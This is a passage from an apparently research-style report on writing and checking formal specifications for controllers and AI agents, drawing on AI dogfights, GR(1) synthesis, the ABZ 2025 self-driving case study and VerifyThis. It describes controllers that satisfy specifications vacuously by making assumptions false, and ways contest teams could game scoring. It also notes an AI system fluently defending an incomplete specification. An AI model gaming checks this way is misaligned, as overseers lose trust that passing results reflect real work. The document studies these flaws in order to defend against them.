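Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations at first lacked rules against overloading the airframe. Because the X-62A, unlike the simulated aircraft, carried people, the programme had to add these rules before the live dogfights. It also adopted requirements that pilots and test staff already worked under. An official update in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world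 flight tests* (2024) lists protection of the flight envelope (the speeds and loads the aircraft can stand), avoidance of collisions with the ground and other aircraft, combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

Most of this was already known. The training rules were in a manual that every fighter pilot has to follow, so nobody had to interview engineers or hold workshops to find them. But somebody had to notice that the rules belonged in the specification, and then get the agents to obey them. Adding each rule to the agents' training as a penalty would be risky. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards based on expert knowledge often encourage behaviour that is unintended or against the spirit of the game.

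### How the programme checked compliance

The official update states that the team trained and tested agents for compliance "in advance of formal verification methods". ACE therefore relied on several layers of testing and supervision. Johns Hopkins APL ran a system that integrated every partner's agents with the X-62A and tested them in simulated dogfights. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that live engagements began only after simulations showed that the behaviour was routinely safe. In the air, the agents flew defensively first, then offensively, and finally nose to nose.

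The aircraft also had automatic "safety trips" to stop dangerous or unethical actions, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The trips covered flight limits, collisions and the use of weapons. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights and reprogrammed the agents nearly every day. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips with letting the team update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness problems. A proof about one version of an agent would not automatically have covered the next. Keeping the safety rules in a separate layer avoids part of that problem, and the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's plan relies on a similar separation.

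A speaker in DARPA's 2024 video, quoted by The War Zone, says there were no violations of the training rules during the campaign. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet in the nose-to-nose engagements, four times the usual minimum, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

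All of this comes from the programme itself. Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the outcome is classified. The statements also omit how often the automatic safety trips intervened. If they intervened often, a clean record would be stronger evidence for the trips than for the agents. Valpiani said in the same video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning agents for flight-critical systems.

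### Tests since the first dogfights

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a more mathematical safety layer, a filter based on control barrier functions, which was tested on the X-62A in September 2024. The value of a control barrier function is positive while the aircraft is inside its limits, and the filter restricts how fast that value may fall towards zero. When the pilot's commands would take the aircraft past a limit, the filter blends in commands from a backup controller. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. However, a human flew these tests, and a pilot can make far fewer such attempts in a week than Heron's agent could in its billions of practice fights.

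Later tests have dropped some of the simplifications of 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight X-62A flights, in which the agent located a live target through a sensor instead of receiving perfect information. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also flown a standard F-16 with an added control kit. The pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several agents at once in its next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements.

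*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that teams in ACE were given a fixed task, fixed observations and actions, and a fixed training method during the build-up to flight. The safety limits may be becoming more flexible. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the Test Pilot School flew an outside supplier's agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules". These rules stop an autonomous aircraft from crossing operational limits that its users set, so users can add limits that neither the supplier nor the organizers thought of.

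## Controllers that pass by making the specification's assumptions false

The dogfighting agents exploited a missing rule. A controller can also pass without doing what the specification's writers wanted if the specification is conditional. When a specification has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold", a controller that makes an assumption false no longer has to deliver the guarantees.

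Much of what engineers know about this problem comes from reactive synthesis, in which software builds a controller directly from a formal specification, without anyone programming or training it. The controller meets its specification by construction, so when it misbehaves, either the specification permits the behaviour or one of its assumptions does not hold in the real world.

### Synthesis as a game

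The software treats the task as a game between the controller and its environment. At each step, the environment sets the inputs, such as sensor readings, and the controller then sets the outputs, such as motor commands. The game never ends. The controller wins if all the guarantees hold or if some assumption fails. A specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that wins against every environment, and the software then returns such a strategy.

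With unrestricted temporal logic, the computing effort can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a fragment called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Its winning condition, as given by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, is

(always eventually p₁) and … and (always eventually pₘ) → (always eventually q₁) and … and (always eventually qₙ)

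"Always eventually p" means that p is true infinitely often. The p's are assumptions about the environment, and the q's are guarantees. A GR(1) specification can also contain starting conditions and rules that apply at every step. For specifications in this form, the effort of synthesizing a controller grows only with the square of the number of states.

### A forklift that stops for ever

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, describe a real robot that was supposed to keep delivering cargo between stations. Running one early controller, it sometimes stopped and never moved again. The manual of Spectra, a specification language and toolset from Tel Aviv University, contains a similar but simpler case with these two assumptions:

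Stations: always eventually (at a station)

Standstill: always (motor stopped → the next station reading is the same as this one)

Each is reasonable by itself. A robot that drives around will keep finding stations, and a parked robot stays where it is. Suppose the guarantee is

Delivery: always eventually (drop cargo at a station)

so that the whole specification reads

(Stations and Standstill) → Delivery

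This example leaves out how the robot picks up its cargo. The engineer intends a controller that drives until it reaches a station, drops its cargo and drives on. But a controller also satisfies the specification if it drops cargo whenever the sensor shows a station and permanently stops the motor as soon as the sensor shows none.

If the sensor first shows "no station" at step 10, the motor stops. Standstill then requires the same reading at step 11 and, because the motor stays stopped, at every later step. But Stations requires a station to appear eventually. No sequence of readings satisfies both, so one of the assumptions is false, and the whole formula is true even if the robot never delivers anything again. If the sensor instead always shows a station, the robot keeps dropping cargo and Delivery holds, so the strategy wins in both cases.

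The Lego forklift's controller also met its specification by making an assumption false. The assumption was that driving forward eventually takes the forklift off a station, but if the forklift drove forward on a station and was still there one step later, the controller stopped it for ever. Maoz and Ringert found the cause by having their tool label every transition in the controller with its purpose, which showed that some transitions served only to keep the environment from fulfilling an assumption. That controller had 80 states, few enough to trace the problem by hand, but the final versions had about 3,000, which was too many.

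Here the controller itself causes the specification to be satisfied vacuously. The forklift's assumptions are compatible as long as the robot keeps moving, so a check that looks only for contradictions among them would find none.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a small maze. The controlled robot must keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. The synthesis tool slugs produced a controller that moves into one of the other robot's corners and stays there. According to the paper, synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

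### Well-separation and how to check it

A set of assumptions is well-separated if no controller can force the environment to violate it from any state that the game can reach. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the idea in 2010, and the usual check reuses the synthesis software. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, describe the steps:

1. Keep all the assumptions.
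2. Remove the controller's starting conditions and its every-step rules.
3. Replace its remaining guarantees with one that is impossible, "always eventually false".
4. Compute the states from which the controller can still win.

No controller can fulfil an impossible guarantee, so one that still wins must do so by making an assumption false. In the Spectra example, the robot wins this altered game from any state away from a station by stopping, so the assumptions are not well-separated. The software can also compute a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. In the manual's example, the core consists of two of the five assumptions, Stations and Standstill.

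Because the check discards the controller's own rules, it can raise an alarm about a trick that one of those rules forbids. If the forklift's specification also contained "never stop away from a station", the check would still flag the two assumptions. Someone has to decide whether each alarm matters.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran their tools on 79 specifications and concluded that this flaw is common. They also found that the tools could identify the flaw and its causes efficiently. That efficiency is plausible, since the check amounts to one more round of the computation that decides realizability, and that computation took less than a second for the forklift.

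Larger specifications are harder to work with. Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 computer science students who wrote 88 specifications for simulated robots and a road junction over a semester. One team reported that each check took at least half an hour once its specification had grown. Another team's tool produced a strategy for forcing a violation, but the strategy had more than 150 states and the team found it "quite impossible to follow".

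Six teams mentioned problems with well-separation, and they often noticed them only after watching the controller run. One team had assumed that an engine fault disappears in the same step that the robot reaches its base. But the environment moves first at each step, so the fault's value is set before the robot moves. A controller could therefore break the assumption just by driving the robot to its base. The team fixed the assumption by letting the fault disappear one step later.

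### What the remedies give up

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare the problem to a football coach who promises to win provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by injuring a player. They argue that a good controller should meet four goals:

- fulfil the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold
- fulfil them as well as possible when the assumptions fail
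- keep trying when success is not certain
- let the environment fulfil its assumptions, or help it to

The plain implication secures only the first of these. Bloem and colleagues went through the alternatives and found none that secures all four. The main ones are:

| Remedy | What it adds | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reading of the implication | The controller must keep its every-step guarantees until the environment breaks an every-step assumption | A controller can still force violations by never doing what it only has to do "eventually" |
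| Error-resilient synthesis | Guarantees survive some violations of the assumptions | No help with violations beyond those |
| Robust synthesis | Small violations of the assumptions lead to only small violations of the guarantees | It plans for the worst case, so the controller may do less than it could in a friendlier environment |
| Best-effort strategies | The controller keeps trying when it can't be sure of winning | It can still win by breaking assumptions |
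| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Each component works with any version of the other that meets its own specification | Sometimes no solution exists, even though two particular programs would work together |
| Synthesis under rationality assumptions | Components cooperate as far as their own goals allow | Correctness, if another component does not act rationally |

GR(1) tools generally use the strict reading, but whether it rules out these controllers depends on how the guarantee is worded, as one of Bloem and colleagues' examples shows. A server must grant every request one step after it arrives, assuming that requests keep coming and that no client repeats a request before the server has granted it. Under the plain implication, a server that never grants anything passes, because the first client waits forever and no further requests arrive, which makes the first assumption false. Under the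 strict reading this server fails, because it misses a grant before the client has violated any assumption. But if the guarantee only requires a grant "eventually", the server never misses a deadline, so it passes even under the strict reading. Contest organizers should therefore put a deadline on every guarantee they can, which signal temporal logic makes easy.

Even an assumption that fails by accident can leave a controller with no obligations. In a later version of the Lego forklift, flickering sensor readings broke the assumption that the robot meets at most two obstacles between stations. The forklift then kept driving forward and no longer stopped at obstacles. Its specification permitted this because it required nothing of the robot once an assumption had failed.

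Majumdar and colleagues also require the controller to leave the environment, at every point in every run, some way of fulfilling its "always eventually" assumptions. With this requirement, their software finds the maze strategy that the designer wanted, in which the robots take turns, and the worst-case effort grows no faster than for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. However, the requirement can't be written as an extra clause. A record of a run in which the other robot never reached its corner isn't enough to determine whether the controller blocked that robot or the robot had a free path and never took it. Telling which happened requires examining the controller and everything the environment could have done. For a neural network that controls a continuous plant, this is probably harder than checking an ordinary clause.

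In *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024), Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even where the specification would allow it. The paper also presents a faster way to detect flawed assumptions.

Conner and colleagues (September 2026) add an inspection of the finished controller. They synthesize supervisors, which choose a robot's next action when the last one succeeds or fails, and have flown a quadcopter with them. Their software reports poor separation but builds the controller anyway. An auditor program then searches the controller for deadlocks, breaches of the communication protocol and states from which it can never reach its goal, and blocks any controller with one of these defects. The auditor proved necessary because some specifications with a fairness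 assumption about retried actions were realizable but produced controllers that could enter cycles from which they could not reach the goal.

Other recent work deals with assumptions that turn out to be wrong. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after the environment violates an assumption, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) removes or weakens individual assumptions and guarantees. Such a repair would change what the teams have to prove, so the organizers would have to make it before the contest starts.

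### Screening a contest specification

The controllers in a contest may be trained networks, but they can exploit the same loophole. A specification for motorway driving might assume "the car behind always keeps a safe distance" and guarantee "no collision". A controller that changes lanes one metre in front of another car immediately makes the assumption false, so it passes even if the cars collide. The strict reading doesn't prevent this, because the assumption has to hold at every step and has already failed by the time of the collision.

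The best repair is usually to reword the assumption so that the environment can satisfy it whatever the controller does. Here it would become "the car behind keeps a safe distance unless the controlled car has just cut in". The final forklift specification has similar exceptions. For example, it assumes that a loaded robot driving forward eventually finds a station unless it stops or reverses. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) argue that an assumption is meaningful only if the environment has a strategy for fulfilling it whatever the agent does. Software can test this by swapping the two players' roles, and MTSA's *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis* page documents a command for it. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, but it is reasonable in a contest, where teams may be searching for any assumption they can break.

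Organizers can run the following checks on any text, whether they wrote it themselves or received it from a team or an expert:

- *Realizability* establishes whether any controller could pass. This check would have exposed the impossible starting speeds in the ARCH-COMP aircraft benchmark. It also catches contradictory clauses that leave a controller no way to comply.
- *Vacuity* checks look for clauses that add nothing. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that such clauses are common and that software can efficiently detect them and locate the cause.
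- *Well-separation* establishes whether a controller could escape its guarantees by breaking an assumption. This check is most valuable when teams write their own assumptions, because they would profit from a breakable one.

GR(1) tools work with variables that take finitely many values. For a plant with real-valued speeds and distances, the organizers would have to check a simplified model of the plant, and the simplification can introduce errors.

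None of these checks can detect a missing clause. If someone deletes a guarantee, such as "no collision" for a car, from a specification that passes all three, the shorter specification also passes. Any controller that satisfied the original also satisfies the shorter one, so it is still realizable. The well-separation check ignores guarantees, so its result doesn't change. No new redundancy appears, because a clause that did not follow from the longer list can't follow from the shorter one.

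All the students in Ma'ayan and Maoz's study found bugs in realizable, well-separated specifications that they had believed were correct. One team had written part of its robot's "freeze mode" as assumptions instead of guarantees, and this mistake did not affect the check for realizability or the check for well-separation.

Researchers found most of these bugs by watching the synthesized controller run in simulation. Contest organizers could do the same with a draft specification before publishing it. But some faults appeared only once in many runs, so several research teams made rare events more frequent or scripted the situations that worried them. Many different controllers can also satisfy the same specification, so a contestant may submit one that behaves quite differently from the synthesized one.

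## Team-written specifications: the ABZ 2025 self-driving case study and VerifyThis

The students in Ma'ayan and Maoz's study wrote specifications for their own robots. In 2025 several research teams wrote specifications for a self-driving car, in a case study set by ABZ, a conference on formal methods. The car is driven along a simulated motorway by a neural network. Every team received the same prose requirements, simulator and trained driving agents. Each wrote its own formal model and safety property, and the conference published the entries as papers.

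### What the document left open

The main safety requirement in the case-study document is that the controlled car must not collide. The document also fixes the size and top speed of the cars. All of them drive in the same direction, the number of lanes never changes, and the controlled car observes its surroundings every t seconds. For the distance to the car ahead, the document suggests a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving:

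safe distance = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/2b − w²/2c

As in the German distance rule, v and b are the car's own speed and braking, w and c are those of the car ahead, and t is the reaction time. RSS adds a, the car's strongest acceleration, because the driver may still be accelerating when the car ahead starts to brake.

The case study's specification looks fairly complete, but Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues needed eleven further assumptions before they could build anything (*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*). They found some of these only by reading the simulator's code and experimenting with the simulator. For example, the controlled car sees only the four nearest cars ahead, and only up to 200 metres away. A car that drives at 40 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs all 200 metres to stop, so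 the safe distance can be longer than the car can see.

Other assumptions define ordinary words. Bombarda and colleagues count a car halfway between two lanes as occupying both. They call the lane to the right "free" if the controlled car would detect no car ahead of it after moving over. A car just behind in that lane doesn't count, so their keep-right rule permits cutting in front of it. They also left out sideways distances because the RSS formula for those needs values they weren't given, such as the maximum sideways acceleration.

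### Four meanings of "safe"

The strongest claim comes from Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. Their theorem for following another car has this shape:

speeds, accelerations and reaction times within limits, and enough room to stop → always (distance ≥ one car length)

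The model treats each car as a point, so a distance of one car length means that the bumpers touch. The guarantee holds for unlimited time. The other car may speed up or brake within its physical limits, whereas in the earlier theorem of Teuber and colleagues it had to hold a constant speed. But the model has only one other car, on a single lane, and Prebet and colleagues prove the case where it is ahead separately from the case where it is behind. The fallback is to brake when the other car is ahead and to accelerate when it is behind, so the two theorems together don't guarantee safety for a car with traffic both ahead and behind.

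Bombarda and colleagues built an enforcer, a program that replaces the driving agent's action when it considers the action unsafe. They used a model checker to prove clauses such as

distance ≤ safe distance → the next action is "slower"

This is a statement about the enforcer's output. Whether the cars collide is a separate matter, which the team tested in simulation.

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) also put a filter, or shield, between the agent and the car. The agent ranks its possible actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one that passes a check. An action passes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) never falls below 2 seconds. Tran and colleagues took this threshold from a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines. To keep the check fast, they limited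 it to the time before the next decision.

*On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) treats safety as robustness. It uses Stark, a tool for analysing physical systems under uncertainty, and RobTL, a logic that Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022) designed to measure how much a disturbance changes a system's behaviour. Stark estimates this change statistically over a finite period.

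| Entry | What "safe" means | Assumptions about traffic | Lanes | Time covered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prebet and colleagues | The cars never collide | One other car, which may do anything within its physical limits | One | Unlimited | Proof, then a check of the network |
| Bombarda and colleagues | The enforcer orders "slower" when the gap is too short | The cars that matter are among the four visible ones | One, plus a three-lane test | One decision (proof), 100 seconds (tests) | Model checking and simulation |
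| Tran and colleagues | Time to collision stays at 2 seconds or more | Cars move as the formal model predicts | One and three | Until the next decision | Model checking while driving |
| Betancourt and Castiglioni | Disturbances change the behaviour only within limits | Unpredictable traffic | Several highway set-ups | Finite | Statistical estimates |

These definitions can give different answers in the same situation. Suppose two cars are driving at 30 metres per second with 25 metres between them. Both can accelerate and brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The controlled car is behind and makes one decision per second. May it keep its speed for the next second?

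If the front car brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 90 metres. The controlled car covers 30 metres before its next decision and another 90 while braking, so it needs a gap of more than 30 metres. The condition that Prebet and colleagues derive gives the same figure and permits only braking. RSS requires 65 metres because it also allows for a second of acceleration, so the enforcer orders "slower".

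Keeping speed is safe under Tran and colleagues' definition, because the cars are equally fast and the time to collision is therefore infinite. Even if the front car brakes throughout the next second, the time to collision only falls to 4.5 seconds. At the next decision the shield would reject everything except braking, but the cars would still collide 4.5 seconds later, with a speed difference of 5 metres per second. A fixed minimum distance has the same weakness. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later shield for simulated highway driving that enforces 20 metres, which this car also satisfies.

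Tran and colleagues report that their shield prevented collisions in the simulator. This result is consistent with the arithmetic because the simulator's cars rarely brake hard.

Bombarda and colleagues' tests show how much the phrase "no collisions" can leave out. The agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer and in one of 800 with it. However, an adversarial agent that the case-study organizers had rewarded for colliding accounted for 200 of the 210 crashes. The ordinary agent never crashed on a single lane, with or without the enforcer.

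One version of the enforcer, called "super safe", keeps the distance a car would need at top speed behind a stationary vehicle. With the ordinary agent on a single lane, it also had no crashes, but the car travelled only 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres without an enforcer. The car braked until no other car was in sight, then the enforcer switched itself off and the agent slowed to a standstill. Bombarda and colleagues noticed this because they had added distance travelled as their own goal. The version that also orders "faster" when the road is clear covered 1.44 kilometres, again without crashing.

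### Where the text and the simulator disagreed

Prebet and colleagues wanted to use their theorem to verify the neural networks that came with the case study. When they examined the networks, they found that the actions in the simulator differed from those in the document.

In the document, "slower" makes the car brake, and "faster" makes it accelerate until it reaches top speed. In the simulator as the organizers had configured it, these commands lower or raise a target speed, and a simple controller adjusts the car's speed to match. If the car is driving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "slower" reduces the target to 15, so the car accelerates. Similarly, "faster" can make the car brake.

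A proof based on the document therefore didn't apply to the networks. The same discrepancy probably affected the enforcer built by Bombarda and colleagues, who used the agents as supplied. They had proved that the enforcer issues the "slower" command when the gap is too short, but in this simulator that command does not always slow the car.

Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to a setting in which commands act directly on the acceleration, and trained a new network. It never crashed in 1,000 simulated runs. They then used NCubeV, a verification tool, to search all the states covered by the theorem for ones where the network picks a forbidden action. After 3.6 hours, the tool had found 14,917 regions of such states.

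The team ran the simulator from one state in each region. With the simulator's normal traffic, 538 of these runs ended in a crash, and braking would have prevented every one. With a front car that made an emergency stop, 3,593 did. In a separate test, the team again drew 1,000 starting states from which the controlled car could still stop in time, but had the front car brake hard and gave the controlled car weaker brakes. With the network in control, the car crashed in 99.6% of these runs.

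Prebet and colleagues traced the failure to differences between the document and the simulator:

- The document lets the front car brake at full strength. The simulator moves the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and in which cars rarely brake hard.
- The document says the controlled car may not always have its full braking power. In the simulator it always does.
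- The simulator seems to start its runs from a small part of the states that the document permits.

The network had been trained under milder conditions than the document describes. To train a second network, the team gave front cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision and drew most starting states from those the theorem covers. They also assumed that the controlled car always has full braking power. The second network again had no crashes in 1,000 runs, this time with a braking front car. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, now with up to five cars on the road. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking front car.

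In 181 of these crashes in normal traffic and 40 with a braking front car, the controlled car crashed even if it braked immediately, which the theorem proves impossible. This happened because the simulator calculated motion in only 10 steps per second. With 100 steps per second, these crashes disappeared, while almost all of the network's own crashes remained. Prebet and colleagues could recognize the simulator's error only because they had a proof to compare it with.

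So the repair did not produce a verified network. However, the first network had no crashes in either kind of traffic when the team filtered its actions at runtime with the condition from the proof. According to the complete results in the team's conference slides, one of the two filters did not reduce the average reward in normal traffic, which was 17.63 with and without it.

This is the strongest evidence from any of these contests that teams who write their own specifications also test the organizers' assumptions. In ARCH-COMP, where participants can work from the code, a climb rate faster than sound appeared in print in both 2021 and 2026. Prebet and colleagues were unlikely to miss that "slower" can mean "accelerate", because they had to turn every sentence about the cars into a formula and then connect the formulas to the simulator.

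The ABZ teams also resolved such conflicts in opposite ways. Prebet and colleagues treated the document as correct and changed the simulator, although they acknowledge that they could have built a different formal model instead. Bombarda and colleagues kept the simulator and added assumptions until their model fitted it. A contest with a winner would need a rule about whether the text or the simulator takes precedence, because otherwise two teams could submit sound proofs about cars that behave differently.

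### VerifyThis: judges who read

If each team writes its own specification, someone has to judge whether it is good. At VerifyThis, a yearly program verification contest, human judges do this. Teams receive a short task in prose, often with a sketch of the program, and typically have 90 minutes to formalize the requirements, write the program and prove it correct with a tool of their choice. The judges assess the solutions for correctness, completeness and elegance, and discuss them with the teams.

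A task from the 2012 contest shows why completeness is a separate criterion. The program receives a list and two positions in it, and must return the length of the longest stretch that is the same from both positions onward. This sounds like one requirement but contains two:

- The stretches of the returned length are the same.
- No longer stretches are the same.

A team that runs out of time may prove only the first clause. A program that always returns zero also satisfies that clause, since two empty stretches are the same. The verification tool accepts the proof because it is correct, but a judge who has read the task will notice that the team left out the requirement that the stretch be the longest.

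Judges could find several of the limits in the ABZ entries the same way. The clauses that Bombarda and colleagues proved never mention a collision, and the theorem of Prebet and colleagues mentions only one other car. Someone who knows what to look for can see both facts within minutes. But finding out that "slower" can speed the car up required running the code, because the error was in the simulator's settings.

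VerifyThis now allows AI-written entries, which changes how much judges have to read. Judges need to read the specifications, but not the proofs. For example, KeYmaera X took 25,689 steps to prove the theorem about a car approaching from behind, and no judge has to read any of them. The theorem is one line long, plus a few pages of definitions. The judges' work therefore grows with the number of entries and the length of their specifications, and AI systems can easily increase both.

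Discussions with the teams may also lose some of their value. Someone who wrote a specification in 90 minutes usually knows which clause is missing and will say so when asked, but someone who submitted an AI system's work may not know, and the system could fluently defend an incomplete specification.

Organizers could limit the length of specifications and require a plain list of everything in the task that the entry doesn't prove. They could disqualify an entry if its list is false or incomplete. AI systems could do a first reading and point out suspicious omissions, as long as a human decides. Independent attackers could also try to break each entry, a check that doesn't depend on a judge's patience.

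### How a team can lower the bar

A team-written specification makes a claim of this form:

for every situation in the operating range: assumptions → guarantee

The team can make its proof easier by weakening the guarantee, strengthening the assumptions or shrinking the operating range. The ABZ entries make all three changes openly and for good reasons, and nobody was competing for points. In a scored contest, a team could make the same changes to win.

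**Weakening the guarantee.** The obvious remedy is a minimum: the organizers write a few clauses that everyone must prove, and teams earn points for anything beyond them. If the minimum were only "no collision", the car that covered 80 metres in 100 seconds would meet it. The organizers would need a clause about progress too, such as

always (road ahead clear → within 10 seconds, speed > 20)

The car that stops on an empty road fails this clause. Requiring a minimum set of clauses brings back some of the risk of organizer-written specifications, but a few clauses are easier to check than a complete specification.

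Organizers could also test every controller against the other teams' guarantees. Suppose the gap in the earlier example is 50 metres. Under Prebet and colleagues' condition, the car may then keep its speed, which they prove is safe. The enforcer's rule requires "slower" at any gap up to 65 metres, so a provably safe controller would fail it. When a controller fails another team's guarantee, the judges should therefore look more closely rather than deduct points automatically.

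**Strengthening the assumptions.** When Prebet and colleagues extended their check to five cars, they assumed that each car drives faster than the one behind it. This kept the problem manageable but excludes the approach to a traffic jam, where the cars farther ahead are slower. A model in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) admits only situations in which the car can still stop before the obstacle. That is reasonable, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears too late. But a team could write a similar condition to exclude obstacles that its controller handles badly.

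The model of the controller or its surroundings can also contain assumptions that are easy to miss. In the logic that KeYmaera X uses, a test such as "the gap exceeds 30 metres" discards every run that fails it. If no run passes, the theorem is vacuously true of any controller. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) is about the risk of such misleading proofs for automated driving. Automatic vacuity checks can catch models in which no run passes, but they would accept an assumption that excludes only the most difficult traffic situations.

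Deducting points for each assumption would be a mistake, because it would penalize Bombarda and colleagues for the eleven they wrote down but not a team that made the same assumptions without stating them. Organizers could instead measure how often the assumptions hold in the simulator, but the ABZ simulator's cars rarely brake hard, so a team could assume "the front car never makes an emergency stop" and get nearly full marks. The network that crashed in 99.6% of the braking runs was trained in this kind of traffic.

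It would be better for the organizers to break the assumptions on purpose and score what happens. They would read each entry's list of assumptions, script situations that violate them one at a time, and record whether the car crashes, brakes or continues as before. Every team would then have a reason to assume less, or at least to build a controller that copes when an assumption fails.

Teams could also submit a monitor that reports when their assumptions no longer hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a driving controller based on RSS, points out that a safety proof leaves open whether it applies to the car's current situation. Prebet and colleagues' experience suggests caution about scoring such monitors, because a contest would have penalized them for the organizers' error. Their simulator differed so much from their model that a strict monitor would have switched off their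 shield in most situations, so they monitored only the most safety-critical conditions.

Organizers can most directly measure how far a team has shrunk the controller's operating range when they know which situations are survivable. In the single-lane case, the starting condition of Prebet and colleagues identifies them. It requires that the controlled car can stop before reaching the stopped front car, even if the front car brakes at its physical maximum and the controlled car brakes only as hard as it always can. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can always brake at 5 metres per second squared therefore needs a gap of more than 90 metres to a stationary vehicle. Any gap is enough if the front car is equally fast and cannot brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. Organizers should not penalize teams for excluding states that fail this condition, but should require them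 to justify any other exclusions.

Teams could still exploit a scoring system that awards points for the percentage of states covered. The difficult states are those close to the limit, where the car must brake at once. A team could exclude the most difficult tenth, lose a tenth of the points and avoid most of the work. Organizers could prevent this by dividing the task into situations, such as "following a car on one lane", and giving credit only for covering every survivable state in a situation.

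Lanes and time are harder to weigh against each other. Prebet and colleagues cover one lane for unlimited time, while Tran and colleagues cover three lanes until the next decision, and no rule for converting lanes into seconds would be convincing. Separate categories would make such a rule unnecessary. If nobody entered the category for three lanes and unlimited time, the organizers would know to ask for that proof next year.

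## Requirements from domain experts: the ten Lockheed Martin challenge problems

The ABZ teams had to decide for themselves what ordinary words such as "free lane" meant. With elicitation, domain experts make such decisions, but someone else may then translate their words into logic. Two research teams did this for some of the same sentences in a set of ten problems from Lockheed Martin and arrived at different formulas.

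Lockheed Martin Aeronautics made the problems to test how well formal verification tools handle realistic flight software, and presented them in 2016. Each has a description, a list of requirements in plain English and a model in Simulink, a program in which engineers draw a control system as connected blocks. The models range from a signal integrator with 45 blocks to a simulation of a single-engined propeller aircraft and its autopilot with 1,357. Another is a small neural network that predicts one number from two others.

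### Three researchers and a restricted English

Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, translated the requirements with FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. FRET users write in a restricted English with fixed slots for the mode, the condition, the component, the timing and the response. For example:

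in roll-hold mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy (no other lateral mode is on)

Every combination of slots has one exact meaning. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, shows its meaning in words and a diagram, and lets the user try it on a short made-up run. The team needed seven of the 112 combinations then available, and three quarters of the requirements used the simplest one, "shall always".

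Three researchers shared the work. A control engineer, acting as the domain expert, wrote the FRET sentences with a requirements expert. A verification expert ran the analysis, and the requirements expert then worked out what each failure meant for the text of the requirements. The control engineer had not written the original requirements.

The team formalized 69 of the 74 requirements. The model checker Kind2 could analyse 64 of these. It proved 23, refuted 23 and left 18 undecided. It could not analyse the other five formalized requirements because they concerned the whole aircraft model, which contains a circular dependency that Kind2 does not accept.

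A refutation does not always reveal a fault. Kind2 can't handle trigonometric functions, so the team replaced the cosine with an unknown value between −1 and 1. One of the resulting counterexamples, on a problem about rotating coordinates, gave the cosine of 0 as 0. Some of the six refutations on that problem may therefore be artefacts.

Verification gave no answer for any of the neural network's four requirements. Specialized tools such as those in ARCH-COMP might do better, but a proof could still establish little. One of the four requires the output to be within 0.01 of a reference value only when the inputs match an entry in a table, so it places no limit on the output for inputs between entries.

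### One autopilot requirement, four versions

In roll-hold mode, an aircraft's autopilot keeps the roll angle (how far the aircraft is banked to one side) at a fixed reference value. Under requirement AP-003c, if the roll angle exceeds 30 degrees when the pilot switches this mode on, the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction.

The first version was roughly

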